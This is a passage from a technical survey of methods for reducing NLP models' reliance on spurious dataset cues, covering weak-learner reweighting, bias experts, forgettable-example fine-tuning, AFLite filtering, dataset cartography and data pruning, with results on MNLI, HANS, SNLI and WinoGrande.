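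Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, used the main model's own shallow layers. They attached a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers, on the theory that the lower layers mostly encode words and syntax. It adds 0.5 million parameters, and the two models reweight each other's examples during training:

- If the shallow classifier gives the correct label a probability b_y above 0.8, the main model's loss on that example gets the weight 1 − b_y. Otherwise the weight is 1.
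- If the main model gives the correct label a probability p_y below 0.5, the shallow classifier's loss gets the weight p_y. Otherwise the weight is 1.

The second rule keeps difficult examples away from the shallow classifier early in training. During training only, the method also adds random noise to the main model's third layer, with the most noise on the tokens that the shallow classifier attends to most.

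### Results on MNLI and HANS

Each cell gives BERT's accuracy, first with ordinary training and then with debiasing. The MNLI figures for Clark and colleagues come from the mismatched data and the others from the matched data.

| Weak learner | Training of the main model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on 2,000 examples (Utama and colleagues) | Reweighting | 84.5 → 81.4 | 61.5 → 68.6 |
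| BERT on 2,000 examples | Product | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| BERT on 2,000 examples | Confidence regularization | 84.5 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 67.7 |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Product | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| TinyBERT | Product and cross-entropy | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Decomposable Attention (Clark and colleagues) | Joint product | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |
| BERT's third layer (Ghaddar and colleagues) | Mutual reweighting and noise | 84.5 → 83.2 | 62.4 → 71.2 |

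Most of the gains on HANS are as large as those from bias-only models designed to detect word overlap. Flattening the weak learner's probabilities raised the accuracy of reweighting on both datasets, to 82.3% on MNLI and 69.7% on HANS. With product of experts, it raised accuracy on MNLI to 81.9% but lowered it on HANS to 66.8%. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the constraint that keeps the two models apart added only 0.2 points on HANS.

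These methods use more prior knowledge than they seem to. Ghaddar and colleagues chose their settings using the challenge sets, and Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using out-of-distribution development data. Both groups used the same settings for every task, which limits the problem.

HANS is also a favourable test because it targets word overlap, which weak learners detect easily. TinyBERT scored 99.8% on the entailed HANS pairs and 0.4% on the non-entailed ones, so on this data it relies almost entirely on overlap. Sanh and colleagues categorised 1,000 of its most confident mistakes on the MNLI training set. In 46% of them it wrongly predicted contradiction, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation word. In 51% it wrongly predicted entailment, mostly when the premise and hypothesis shared five or more words. For example, it took "Conservatives concede that some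 safety net may be necessary" to entail the same sentence about Democrats.

Results on other datasets give some evidence of a broader benefit. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested them on four other NLI datasets. With a bias-only model for word overlap, accuracy rose on two datasets and fell by about half a point on the other two. With the weak learner, accuracy rose on all four, by 1.1 points on average.

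### When the weak learner learns the task

A weak learner may also get an example right by using valid features, and the main model then loses training signal it needs. Under Xiong and colleagues' product-of-experts formula, the main model would have nothing left to learn if the weak learner predicted the true probabilities.

Sanh and colleagues tried weak learners ranging from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. With the largest, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its MNLI accuracy was 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing. When Clark and colleagues trained their weak learner first and froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes little better than chance. They concluded that the weak learner had learned far more than the bias.

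Even the smaller learners do not rely only on known cues. Utama and colleagues trained ten of their BERT models on little data and tested them on MNLI. The models scored 56% to 59% on examples that a word-overlap classifier gets wrong and 79% to 85% on those it gets right. The gap confirms that they use overlap, but 56% is far above chance, so they must also have learned other cues or part of the task.

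In one MNLI pair from Ghaddar and colleagues, one sentence mentions trouble with a man's knees and the other says he is "in tip-top condition". The sentences contradict each other without using a negation word, yet the shallow classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.77 without the reweighting rule and 0 with it. Removing the rule also lowered the main model's accuracy to 81.5% on MNLI and 64.6% on HANS.

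The evidence on shallow layers is mixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, put a classifier on each layer of a BERT trained on QQP. The classifiers on the first five layers did almost as well as those higher up on pairs where word overlap predicts the label, but much worse on pairs where overlap misleads. This supports the assumption that shallow layers capture the bias. However, adding features from those layers back to the finished model slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary data, so the layers also contained useful features.

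Results depend heavily on how the method uses the shallow layer. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on the product of its own probabilities and those of a fourth-layer classifier, HANS accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Clark and colleagues got no gain on MNLI from the third or sixth layer. But when Wang and colleagues added the fourth layer's vector to the top layer's during training and removed it at test time, HANS accuracy rose from 62.3% to 72.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.8%. This is also a form of product of experts, because the final classifier is linear and adding the vectors adds their scores. The main difference from multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities is that the final classifier applies the same weights to both vectors, and Wang and colleagues do not fully explain why that helps so much.

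### Bias experts

A weak learner should quickly become confident on biased examples and remain less confident on anti-biased ones. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* that the usual loss function works against this. They compared ordinary three-way training with binary training, in which a model decides only whether an example has one particular label. On MNLI and FEVER, the three-way model became confident on biased examples more slowly than the binary model and ended up less confident on them. On anti-biased examples, it became confident sooner and ended up more confident.

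They trace the problem to softmax, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1, so evidence against two labels counts as evidence for the third. If a neutral pair contains no negation and little overlap, a model that has learned the cues for the other two labels can confidently answer "neutral" without any cue for neutral, and the method then treats the pair as biased.

Jeon and colleagues replaced the single weak learner with three binary ones, which they call bias experts. They first train a TinyBERT in the usual way and record q, the probability it gives to the correct label of each pair. Then they train one expert per label, also a TinyBERT. The entailment expert's loss gives entailed pairs a weight of q^0.2 and all others a weight of (1 − q)^0.2. An easy entailed pair, with q = 0.9, gets a weight of 0.98, and a hard one, with q = 0.1, gets 0.63. Pairs with other labels get 0.63 when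 q = 0.9 and 0.98 when q = 0.1. The entailment expert therefore concentrates on the cues for entailment. A softmax over the experts' outputs gives the probabilities for the product of experts, and the main model trains as in Sanh and colleagues' second version.

| Weak learner | MNLI (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary TinyBERTs | 83.1 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |
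| Extra weights only | 83.0 | 94.4 | 42.7 | 68.5 |
| Binary experts only | 82.8 | 94.9 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Binary experts and extra weights | 82.7 | 93.5 | 51.8 | 72.6 |

The binary experts improve accuracy more than the weights do, which fits the diagnosis, and using both works better than using either alone. Over Sanh and colleagues' model, accuracy on non-entailed pairs improved from 66.0% to 83.7% for lexical overlap, but only from 18.0% to 26.4% for subsequences and from 40.1% to 45.2% for constituents.

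Training the experts for fewer steps recovers some MNLI accuracy. With 10,000 steps, the main model scored 83.3% on MNLI and 71.0% on HANS, matching Sanh and colleagues on MNLI and beating them by 3 points on HANS. On FEVER-Symmetric, the full method raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.1% without loss on the ordinary data. The binary experts cannot help on QQP because it has only two labels. Jeon and colleagues gained only 0.7 points over the best earlier result on PAWS, and accuracy on QQP fell from 91.0% to 86.8%.

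### Fine-tuning again on forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used a weak learner without changing the loss. They trained a simple classifier for five epochs and recorded which training examples it got right after each epoch. An example is forgettable if the classifier gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right at all. With a bag-of-words classifier, 63,390 of MNLI's 392,703 training examples were forgettable. They then trained BERT for three epochs on the full data and for three more, at a lower learning rate, on only the forgettable examples.

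The forgettable examples contain many anti-biased ones. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so negation no longer indicates contradiction. Word overlap is higher for non-entailed pairs than for entailed ones, the reverse of the pattern in MNLI as a whole.

A second round of training on selected examples raised HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. The same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of examples rather than the extra training. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8%. The larger XLNet-large improved from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS.

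The first round of training is necessary. BERT trained only on the forgettable examples scored 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS, while BERT trained on the same number of random examples scored 79.9% and 51.8%. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT only on the examples that BERT itself had forgotten, it scored 49.6% and 37.9%.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in how readily the model answers "entailment". Before the second round, BERT could already tell many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones, but only if the probability threshold for predicting entailment was set very high. After the second round, the best threshold was the usual 0.5.

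Simple weak learners can miss some cues. Taking the forgettable examples from a bag-of-words model brought no improvement on the hard subset of MNLI, which targets hypothesis-only cues, or on two other sets of difficult NLI examples. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took them from a network that read only the hypothesis, accuracy on the hard subset rose from 76.5% to 78.0%, but this required knowing in advance where the cue was. With TinyBERT as the weak learner, Sanh and colleagues' product-of-experts model scored 76.5% on the hard subset, against 77.0% for ordinary training, and adding cross-entropy raised its score only to 77.6%.

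### Finding cues and testing them directly

Each logical rule in *UNMASK* describes a cue, whereas a weak learner gives only a probability for each example. To find the rules, a large language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example, for instance by checking whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list. From 5,000 MNLI examples it produced 625 candidate rules, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

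Statistical tests then check whether each rule occurs with a label more often than chance would allow, first on one part of the examples and again on a held-out part. The main measure is the odds ratio, the odds of the label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. The ten best rules go on to the next stage.

A model may not rely on a correlation in the data, so the pipeline tests whether it does. It first takes examples where the rule holds but the correct label differs from the one the cue predicts, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's label unusually often. A language model then makes a small edit to each example that removes the cue but keeps the correct label. The pipeline reruns the rule to confirm that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks that the relation between the sentences is unchanged. The model counts as using the cue if the probability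 it assigns to the cue's label drops after the edits by a statistically significant amount that also exceeds a set minimum.

BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten rules.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in the label's probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
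| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

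The search found overlap, negation and length, the cues that people had taken years to document in NLI data. The last rule has the highest odds ratio but fails the test. *UNMASK* presents this as proof that a strong correlation need not affect the model. But the rule's measured effect is about as large as the negation rule's, and it is true for only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

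Sentiment analysis served as a control. There the search found words such as "awesome" and "worst", which correlate with the label because they express sentiment. None of the 13 rules that the researchers could test had a significant effect when the edits preserved the sentiment.

The edits are the weak point of the method. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. But an edit can change more than the target pattern, and when several rules apply to one example, the edit removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each rule's effect. Removing word overlap, for example, requires paraphrasing, which may make a pair harder even for a model that ignores overlap.

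A variant of the product of experts that used the confirmed rules as inputs to its bias-only model raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. The gain looks large because ordinary training reached only 52.4% in these experiments. The final score is no better than those of the weak learners above.

The rules helped more in toxicity detection. Six of the ten rules that the search found mention groups such as Muslims or black people, whose names correlate with toxic comments in the training data. Deep feature reweighting on groups defined by nine of the rules raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. Single-word rules that went through the same statistical filter gave 68.2%. With the product of experts, however, single-word rules gave 69.3% and the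 search's rules 66.0%.

The search also covers data for reward models, in which people marked the better of two chatbot answers. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161. In one set of questions, none of 95 candidate rules passed the statistical tests. Either that set has no surface cues, or it has cues that a line of code cannot express, such as topic or style.

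## Filtering by model predictions: AFLite and dataset cartography

Like the weak-learner methods, filtering can use a simple model's predictions, but it deletes the examples that are easy for that model instead of reducing their influence on training. Researchers also filter test data so that a model cannot score well using cues alone. A filtered dataset can be a harder test without being better training data.

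### Adversarial filtering in SWAG

The technique began as a way to build new datasets. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption (for instance, a woman on stage sits down at a piano), the start of the next ("she...") and four possible endings. The right ending usually comes from the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

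Machine-written endings differ in style from human ones, so a classifier might pick out the real ending without considering the context. To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues generated 1,023 wrong endings per question and searched for nine that were hard to tell from the real one:

1. Assign nine wrong endings to each question.
2. Split the questions at random, and train a classifier on 80% of them to recognise real endings.
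3. In the other 20%, find the wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. Replace two of these per question with unused endings that it scores higher.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features. One used the lengths of the texts and the probabilities the language model assigned to them, one the unordered words, one short word sequences, and one the order of the 100 most common words, with other words reduced to their part of speech. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the results and removed questions where a machine-written ending was also plausible. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models at the time scored below 60%. *HellaSwag* (2019) built a successor with the same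 procedure and stressed that the questions stay difficult however they are split into training and test sets.

Adversarial filtering needs a large supply of replacement answers, which most datasets do not have. It also retrains its classifier in every round, which takes a lot of compute if the classifier is as large as BERT.

### AFLite and the construction of WinoGrande

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) avoids both problems by deleting whole examples and training only linear classifiers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WINOGRANDE* while building a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about pronouns. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Language models had reached about 90% accuracy on a variant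 of the challenge, and the team suspected that spurious cues explained part of that accuracy.

Crowd workers wrote 77,000 new questions in such pairs. To keep them from repeating themselves, Sakaguchi and colleagues asked them to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these questions, discarded them, and used the fine-tuned model to convert the other 47,000 into vectors. AFLite then reduced the 47,000 questions to 12,282.

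Some of the questions AFLite deleted had a cue that is hard to find by counting words. In one, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The word "exciting" is positive and so is the description of the balls, so a model can answer by matching sentiment. Sakaguchi and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far apart the vectors for the two answers lay. A filter based on word-label statistics reduced the separation only from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite reduced it to 0.12. However, AFLite sometimes deleted only one question of a pair. About a third of the final questions have no partner, so they lack the built-in balance between the two answers.

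On the WinoGrande test set, which had been filtered with AFLite, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa reached that score after training on 40,938 questions, including those that AFLite had removed. When trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, RoBERTa and BERT did no better than chance. RoBERTa scored 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered training set.

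### How AFLite scores an example

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to existing datasets and explained what it approximates. On SNLI the algorithm works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data and set that 10% aside. Use the network to turn each remaining example into a vector, which stays fixed from then on.
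2. Split the examples at random into 50,000 for training and the rest for testing. Train a linear classifier on the first part, and record its prediction for every example in the second.
3. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
4. Compute each example's predictability score, which is the share of its recorded predictions that are correct.
5. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, provided that each score is at least 0.75.
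6. Return to step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than 10,000 reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

The score of example i is

score(i) = (correct predictions for i) / (all predictions for i when it was outside the training part)

About 495,000 examples remain after step 1, so in the first round each example falls outside the training part in about 58 of the 64 splits. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", the label is contradiction, and 55 of the 58 classifiers get it right. Its score is 0.95, and AFLite probably deletes it at once. An entailed hypothesis with a misleading "no" might be right in only 9 of 58, a score of 0.16, and stay in every round. A third example with 45 correct predictions scores 0.78, which is above the threshold but perhaps not among the top 10,000, so it stays for now. After several rounds, the classifiers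 train on data with fewer spurious cues and might get it right in only 40 of 57 splits, a score of 0.70. AFLite then keeps it unless the score rises again.

The ideal that AFLite approximates is the subset S of the dataset D that solves

minimize R(Φ, S, M) over all S with at least n examples

where Φ stands for the fixed vectors, M for the family of classifiers (here linear ones) and n for the minimum size. R, the representation bias, is the expected accuracy of a classifier that trains on a random part of S and predicts the labels of the rest. If R is low, the vectors give such a classifier little to exploit.

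Nobody can search all subsets, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. But if the held-out parts always have the same size, R is just the average of the expected scores:

R = (1/|S|) · Σ score(i)

Deleting the highest-scoring examples therefore approximates the quickest way to lower R. It is not exact because each deletion changes the data that later classifiers train on, and so changes the scores of the remaining examples. AFLite recomputes the scores in every round but does not account for how deletions will affect later scores. Recomputing makes a large difference. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the most predictable SNLI examples in one step with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining data, compared with 62.6% on a set of the same size filtered by AFLite.

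They also tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which examples carried a cue. The data points lay in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, but 75% of them had extra features that revealed the class. Filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 74–84% to 51–53%, so the cue was no longer useful. A non-linear classifier that could solve the real task also lost 6 to 13 percentage points, probably because it had been using the cue too.

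### Filtered SNLI as training data

To test filtering as a debiasing method, Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa-large on the remaining examples. For comparison, they trained it on the full dataset and on a random subset of 182,000. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
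|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI, 550,000 examples | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random subset, 182,000 examples | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered SNLI, 182,000 examples | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The random subset did worse than the full data on all three heuristics, so the gain from filtering did not come from having fewer examples. After filtering, accuracy on subsequences and constituents was still below the 50% expected from guessing. The constituent result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15.2 points between runs.

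These figures leave out the entailed pairs, where product of experts and reweighting had lost much of what they gained on the non-entailed pairs. The omission matters because filtering changed the mix of labels. Le Bras and colleagues noted that filtered SNLI contains many more neutral examples than contradictions. HANS counts both labels as non-entailment, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "neutral" would also do better on the non-entailed pairs.

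Filtering helped little on two other collections, NLI Diagnostics and the stress tests. NLI Diagnostics consists of handwritten examples sorted by the skill they require, and the stress tests measure reasoning ability and resistance to irrelevant text and typing errors.

| Test | Full SNLI (%) | Filtered SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics, knowledge of the world | 51.8 | 53.9 |
| Diagnostics, logic | 57.8 | 58.7 |
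| Diagnostics, who did what to whom | 72.6 | 69.9 |
| Diagnostics, word meaning | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| Stress, reasoning competence | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| Stress, irrelevant text | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Stress, typing errors | 79.8 | 79.5 |

Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. Le Bras and colleagues concluded that the filtered model matched or beat the full one throughout, but it scored 2.7 points lower on questions about who did what to whom, a gap of about twice the standard deviation. The model trained on the random subset scored highest on world knowledge, at 56.4%.

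Adversarial NLI gave a more positive result. People wrote its hypotheses to fool a model, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. Le Bras and colleagues further fine-tuned their SNLI models on each round's training data. Training first on filtered rather than full SNLI raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. They did not repeat these runs with different random seeds, so the small gain in the second round is weak evidence of an improvement.

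Filtering did not help on images. Le Bras and colleagues cut ImageNet to 40% of its photos and tested EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photos. The network scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full collection. They attributed the contrast with language partly to pretraining. RoBERTa has already learned a great deal from unlabelled text before training on SNLI, whereas the image network was trained from scratch and needed the data.

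### Filtered SNLI as a harder benchmark

For the second use, Le Bras and colleagues filtered more aggressively and also filtered the test examples. They varied the adversary, the network that supplies the fixed vectors. The weakest adversary was ESIM, an older NLI network with pretrained word vectors. The three right-hand columns give results for models trained and tested on filtered data.

| Accuracy (%) | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
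|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

RoBERTa lost 30 points on the data filtered with its own vectors. The smaller training set explains only 4.3 of them, since a random subset of the same size still gave 88.3%. The hypothesis-only model fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so AFLite removed many hypothesis-only cues even though it does not specifically target them. Some probably remain, because always guessing the most common label would probably be right less than 48.5% of the time, though more than a third now that neutral examples are more frequent.

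A stronger adversary makes the benchmark harder. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the same in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, where they filtered evaluation data with 18 different adversaries. On two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's performance fell disproportionately compared with other models. A benchmark filtered with RoBERTa's vectors is therefore a doubtful way to compare RoBERTa with other models. It also distorts the comparison with people. RoBERTa was ahead of people on full SNLI, but fell behind them by 3.4 points on the data filtered with ESIM, 8.9 with BERT and 15.2 with RoBERTa. Part of that gap comes from choosing the questions that RoBERTa gets wrong.

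Le Bras and colleagues repeated the experiment on MultiNLI and on QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, going by the paper's text, which gives 66.2% as the MultiNLI result. The paper's table swaps the dataset names, but the text is almost certainly right, because Swayamdipta and colleagues got 90.2% on MultiNLI and 93.7% on QNLI in a separate experiment with RoBERTa-large on the unfiltered data, run for their work on dataset cartography.

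### What the fall in human accuracy means

Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% when AFLite filtered SNLI with RoBERTa. Le Bras and colleagues calculated both figures from the five labels per example already in SNLI's validation data, so the drop means that annotators had disagreed more often about the examples that AFLite kept.

AFLite deletes predictable examples, and an example can be predictable because it is easy. One deleted pair has a premise about a little girl with a hat and the hypothesis "The girl is wearing a hat," so the label follows from the text. The vectors AFLite uses come from a network already trained on 10% of the task, and they encode something about how the two sentences relate as well as any spurious cues. A linear classifier can use either to predict the label, and AFLite does not distinguish between the two cases. A hypothesis-only model is safer in this respect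 because it cannot compare the sentences.

Deleting easy, correctly labeled examples raises the share of examples with doubtful labels. In one pair that AFLite kept, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, the hypothesis is that a man is giving a speech, and the label is neutral. Many readers would call this entailment. A classifier that has learned the task will keep predicting a different label from the one given, so the example's predictability score stays low and AFLite never removes it. The filtered benchmark then measures agreement with questionable labels as well as reasoning, and a model trained on the filtered data learns from those labels.

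Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that removing genuinely easy examples may be a limitation of their method, and suggested that later filters should try to preserve human accuracy. Human accuracy fell only about a third as much as RoBERTa's, so label errors and the loss of easy examples probably do not explain all of the model's decline. But the 30-point drop does not measure the share of RoBERTa's accuracy that came from cues.

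### Dataset cartography

Dataset cartography separates the easy examples from the doubtful ones by watching a model as it trains. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large on a whole dataset and recorded, after each pass through the data (an epoch), the probability p_e(y) that the model gave to each example's correct label y. They then computed two numbers per example over the E epochs:

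confidence μ = (1/E) · Σ p_e(y)

variability σ = √( (1/E) · Σ (p_e(y) − μ)² )

Confidence is the mean of the probabilities and variability is their standard deviation. Three made-up examples over six epochs show the regions that appear when one plots the two numbers against each other:

| Region | Probability of the correct label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
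| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Most examples in SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI and WinoGrande are easy to learn. "Ambiguous" means only that the model's predictions for an example keep changing during training, though some of these examples also confuse people. AFLite ranks examples on a single scale, so it keeps both the ambiguous and the hard ones, whereas cartography can keep the ambiguous ones without the hard ones.

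Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of each dataset, chosen in different ways. The table gives accuracy first on ordinary validation or test data, then on out-of-distribution data. The out-of-distribution test was NLI Diagnostics for SNLI and MultiNLI, Adversarial SQuAD for QNLI, and the original Winograd challenge for WinoGrande.

| Training data | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) | QNLI (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
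|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 86.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 | 73.3 / 85.6 |
| Hardest third | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 | 77.9 / 87.2 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 | 78.7 / 87.6 |

Models trained on the most ambiguous third of the data did better than models trained on the full dataset on every out-of-distribution test, by 1.6 to 2.2 points, and lost at most 1 point on ordinary data. These gains are consistent but small, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, which makes small differences less reliable. On the two WinoGrande tests, training on a third chosen by AFLite gave scores of 76.8% and 86.6%, both lower than with the ambiguous third. Training on the third that the model was most confident about gave 69.4% and 83.9%. Selecting ambiguous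 examples doesn't save computing time, because finding them requires training on all the data first.

Easy examples turned out to be necessary for training. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut WinoGrande to its most ambiguous 17% or less, RoBERTa did no better than chance, although it could learn from random subsets of the same size. When they replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples, training succeeded, and RoBERTa beat its accuracy with the random subset on ordinary data, but not on out-of-distribution data. A shortage of easy examples may also explain why RoBERTa learned nothing from the 9,248 WinoGrande questions that remained after filtering, about 23% of the training set.

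The hard region contains many label errors. To check this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, chosen from the easy region, and retrained. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence, and a simple classifier given only each example's confidence separated them perfectly from the rest in a balanced test. On the original data, the classifier flagged 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of its flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or truly ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

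The lower the model's confidence on an example, the more SNLI's annotators tended to disagree about its label. This fits the fall in human accuracy after AFLite, since low-confidence examples are the kind that linear classifiers fail to predict and that AFLite therefore keeps. If all 15,000 flagged examples survived the cut to 92,000, they would make up about a sixth of the filtered dataset, compared with 3% of the original.

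### Pruning data to remove spurious correlations since 2025

Much research on data pruning aims to save computing time by finding a small subset (a coreset) that trains a model nearly as well as the full dataset. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such subsets make models rely more or less on spurious cues. They tested five difficulty scores on ten datasets, eight of images and two of text. One of the scores, EL2N, is the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right label and 0 for the others.

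Scores computed from a model's training, such as EL2N, picked out anti-biased examples better than chance. The hardest examples by EL2N therefore formed the least biased subsets, as AFLite's approach would suggest. The table gives worst-group accuracy, as in the group DRO results, for models trained on 40% of the data, chosen by EL2N. Waterbirds is a set of bird photos in which 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. CivilComments is a collection of online comments for toxicity detection.

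| Examples kept | Waterbirds (%) | MultiNLI (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 60.5 | 77.4 |
| Hardest | 74.6 | 46.0 | 63.0 |
| Spread over all levels of difficulty | 73.1 | 65.6 | 51.7 |
| Closest to the median difficulty | 50.5 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Easiest | 30.2 | 46.0 | 43.2 |

Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping the hardest examples, provided that the subset is large enough. Their results support this for Waterbirds but not for the two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the hardest 40% did more than 14 points worse than a random 40%. A subset spread over all levels of difficulty helped on MultiNLI but did even worse than the hardest 40% on CivilComments. No rule for choosing examples by EL2N worked on both text datasets.

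Balancing the groups was not enough either. When Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of two image datasets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than that from random selection. One likely reason is that mislabelled and highly unusual examples get high difficulty scores. Leaving out the hardest 3% restored some of the lost accuracy in very small subsets. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, found that two popular pruning methods fail when many labels are wrong. They also found that successful pruning depends on how the samples interact, which AFLite's greedy deletions do not account for.

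In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) recommend deleting the biased examples that would be hardest to classify without the cue, which is almost the opposite of AFLite's approach. They drew a line through 100 images of one class in a standard image dataset, 0.2% of the training data, and then tested the network on images of a different class with the same line. The network mistook nearly all of the test images for the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest of that class, and almost none when they were the easiest. The cue helps little on images the network can already recognise, but it lowers the loss on difficult ones.

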